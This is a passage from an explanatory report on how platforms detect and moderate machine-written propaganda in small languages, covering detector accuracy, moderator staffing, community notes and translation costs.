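Software might be able to tell whether a model wrote the Sfax post. Lucas and colleagues also trained their models for this task. The table gives LaBSE's F1 scores, first for telling human text from machine text, then for a harder task that adds two categories, machine translations and texts that a person and a model wrote together.

| Task | Test languages | Trained on other languages | Trained on all languages |
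|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine | High-resource | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| Human or machine | Low-resource | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| Four categories | High-resource | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Four categories | Low-resource | 61.4 | 82.0 |

After training on all the languages, the detector did better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, possibly because models still write low-resource languages badly enough for their text to be recognizable. If so, the advantage will shrink as models improve. The texts in this test came from models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which are well behind today's best. Erdocia and Walsh cite research with a similar pattern, in which early detectors did much worse when moved from one language to another, but later ones fine-tuned on several languages became competitive.

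An F1 score of 93 sounds good enough to act on, but machine-written propaganda is probably a small share of what people post. Suppose a detector catches 93 per cent of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 7 per cent of human ones, and that 100 of every 10,000 posts come from a machine. The detector would flag

- 0.93 × 100 = 93 machine-written posts
- 0.07 × 9,900 = 693 human posts

Only 12 per cent of the flagged posts would be machine-written. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of human posts. Very short posts are even harder to classify, and a reader judging tweets in Arabic dialects did no better than chance.

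Correctly flagging a post as machine-written is also weak evidence of an influence operation. Many honest people use chatbots to translate posts or correct spelling, perhaps most often in languages that schools barely teach. In the four-category test, the models most often confused such joint work with fully machine-written text. A platform that removed everything machine-written would therefore remove posts by some of the people it was trying to protect.

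### Human review

Human moderators may decide cases that software cannot. Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages with around 10 million speakers. They interviewed moderators, users and company staff and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Moderators mostly work for outsourcing companies, and some said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. In an eight-hour shift with the one hour of breaks they described, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item.

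A moderator who reviews a post from Sfax, Tunisia, may not know the dialect. Companies give Arabic-speaking moderators material from across the Arab world, so a Tunisian may have to judge posts from the Gulf. Kenyans review most Swahili posts, including those from Tanzania, partly because outsourcing companies prefer not to apply for visas for foreign workers. Some Tamil moderators see only an English machine translation and do not know what the original language was.

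Moderation of Quechua is the weakest of the four languages. One large platform first hired moderators who speak indigenous languages only a few years ago. They worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and harmful posts stayed up when a Quechua insult had no Spanish equivalent. Some users told the researchers that they post in Quechua instead of Spanish because often nobody moderates it. An influence operator could also post in Quechua to avoid moderation.

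Platforms also remove too much. In the survey, 58 per cent of Tamil, 42 per cent of Quechua, 41 per cent of Maghrebi Arabic and 22 per cent of Swahili respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The respondents were frequent users, not a representative sample, and some of the removals may have been justified. Still, the figures are a reason to be careful with any proposal to catch more propaganda by filtering small languages more aggressively.

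JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, has avoided many of these problems by assigning moderators to posts from their own countries and relying little on automation. The site has about three million users, and Elswah and colleagues doubt that a much larger platform could easily copy its approach.

The best figures on moderators come from the European Union. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish reports that cover their moderators' linguistic expertise at least every six months. Euronews (2024) used TikTok's report for the first half of 2024, when the company had 6,354 moderators in the EU. The speaker numbers in the table are approximate.

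| Language | Speakers | TikTok moderators | Speakers per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 1.3 million | 6 | 217,000 |
| Croatian | 4 million | 8 | 500,000 |
| Maltese | 500,000 | 0 | none available |

Across the EU, TikTok had one moderator for about every 71,000 residents. The Croatian team also moderated Serbian posts, so its real ratio was worse than the one in the table. Irish and Maltese had no dedicated moderators.

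TikTok has since made large cuts. It had 3,738 moderators in the EU in the first half of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). If the Estonian team shrank in proportion, three or four people remain. In the same six months, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, and Social Media Today reports that software removed 94.1 per cent of them without human review.

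Other platforms are no better staffed for small languages. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, compared reports that Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube published between December 2024 and April 2025, and found very limited capacity in the less widely spoken languages. Between mid-2023 and autumn 2024, Meta, YouTube and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages, while X, LinkedIn and Snapchat reported none for several, according to The Media Leader. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that the languages for which X has no moderators account for an average of 31 per cent of tweets in the countries where they are official. It also found that languages of the Global South received on average 55 per cent of the moderator allocation for English on YouTube and 7.5 per cent on X.

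Even where a platform has moderators for a language, they may review only a small share of harmful posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated how much hate speech Twitter's moderators could have reviewed at the staffing levels the company reported for August to October 2023, just after it became X. The share ranged from about 1 per cent in Spanish to 25 per cent in German. In Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, moderation would have prevented almost none of users' exposure to hate. Spanish is one of the world's best-resourced languages, so plentiful text does not guarantee enough moderators. Falsehoods are usually harder to judge than hate speech, so there is probably little chance that a person would review the Sfax post in time.

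The Digital Services Act exposes these gaps but does not require platforms to close them. Erdocia and Walsh find that platforms' mandatory risk assessments rarely treat languages separately, and that regulators have not yet opened a case over harm in a minority language. The Act also does not protect voters in Tunisia, which is outside the EU.

### Fact-checks and notes

A fact-checker who noticed the Sfax claim could settle it with one phone call. Erdocia and Walsh report that The Journal, the news outlet that runs Ireland's main fact-checking operation, now spends more effort sifting through online claims than checking them. Fact-checkers may never see a claim made in a language that few of them read.

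Fact-checks also have to reach the people who saw the falsehood. The Journal found that many first-generation Polish immigrants in Ireland hardly knew its work, so it translated explanatory articles into Polish and distributed them through Polish Saturday schools, where teenagers took them home to their parents. The project worked but ended when the money ran out. Irish law requires some public information to appear in Irish but has no such requirement for Polish.

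Funding for fact-checkers became less secure in January 2025, when Meta, one of their biggest customers, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. X already had such a system, Community Notes, in which users add context to posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

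This rule makes it harder for one political camp to control the notes, but it needs many raters. Suppose one user in 2,000 rates notes. A language with 20 million users on the platform would have 10,000 raters, while a language with 100,000 users would have 50, of whom only a handful might see any given note. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of notes in Greek script, points out that a small language may have too few raters even if they hold a fair mix of views. A small pool may also be easier to capture. An operator's 20 patient fake accounts would have little effect among 10,000 raters but could block or promote notes among 50.

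*Community Notes* (2025) compares participation in X's programme across languages. Its findings suggest that user-written notes take time to become established and that time alone is not enough, so they may do little against misinformation in languages with few contributors. Notes also depend partly on professional fact-checking. Erdocia and Walsh cite a study by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita, which found that The Journal, despite its small size and Irish focus, was at times among the fact-checking sources cited most often in notes worldwide. This suggests that there is little professional fact-checking in languages other than English.

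Labels for AI-generated material are no substitute, because many items are never labelled, as with the AI campaign videos in Bangladesh. If the Sfax claim spreads through encrypted WhatsApp groups, hardly any of these defences apply, because the platform cannot read the messages. Some fact-checkers run tiplines where users can forward suspicious messages, but researchers have barely begun to study closed groups in minority languages.

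### What better models give defenders

The improvements that help operators write in small languages also help the people trying to stop them. In Lucas and colleagues' tests of cross-lingual transfer, training on all the languages together raised the average score for spotting falsehoods by 9 points in low-resource languages and by less than 3 in high-resource ones. On languages the models had not been trained on, grouping the training languages by family or script scored 15 to 16 points higher than mixing them at random.

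Erdocia and Walsh describe several other gains. Ordinary fine-tuning largely fails for languages whose scripts are rare in a model's training data, but researchers got usable classifications in Tigrinya by adding word-by-word or sentence-by-sentence translations to the prompt. This method needs a dictionary instead of thousands of labelled examples, but it has not yet been shown to detect propaganda. In India, a team that trained software to recognise novelty and emotion as well as misinformation improved its results by roughly 7 to 28 per cent. Detection also improves when software compares a claim with reporting in other languages, which could help with the Sfax post if a French-language newspaper had covered the opening hours.

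Translation is now cheap enough for a platform to read everything. On the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of $454 for turning 100,000 English comments into Amharic with GPT-6.2 Sol, translating them back into English would cost about a third as much:

*44.16 × $2 + 6 × $10 = $148*

A platform would have to translate the honest comments too. Translating a million Amharic comments a day would cost about $540,000 a year with Sol, or about $27,000 with GPT-6 Luna, whose translations may be worse. Either sum is small for a company the size of Meta, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving Amharic comments unread. But a translation may lose the slur or local reference that makes a post harmful, and the leading chatbots recently did very badly at recognising propaganda in Kinyarwanda.

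Better software at one step can achieve only so much when other steps are weak. Suppose a platform identifies the language of 95 per cent of false posts correctly, its classifier flags 65 per cent of those, and moderators get to 5 per cent of the flagged posts in time. It would catch

*0.95 × 0.65 × 0.05 = 3.1 per cent*

A classifier that flagged 95 per cent would raise the share caught to 4.5 per cent. With the original classifier and enough moderators to review half of the flagged posts, the platform would catch 31 per cent.

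A platform could let the classifier remove posts without human review, as TikTok mostly does. In a small language, the classifier's mistakes would then become wrongful removals, and few staff could correct them on appeal. Models could also review flagged posts in place of people, but no one has shown that they can do so reliably in languages like Tigrinya.

Platforms also make little use of existing expertise. Elswah and colleagues met researchers who had built datasets for their own dialects with help from students and friends, and who felt that technology companies ignored them. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. Their paper, *Think Outside the Data*, treats the failures as systemic, not just the result of a shortage of data.

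Ecuador has adopted a stricter rule, under which courts may not use AI in cases involving speakers of Kichwa or Shuar, two indigenous languages, until a system has proved as reliable in those languages as in Spanish. Erdocia and Walsh suggest this rule as a model for public services in Europe. A platform could apply the same test before letting a classifier remove posts automatically. Until the classifier passed, the platform would have to hire people who read the language or leave false posts up.
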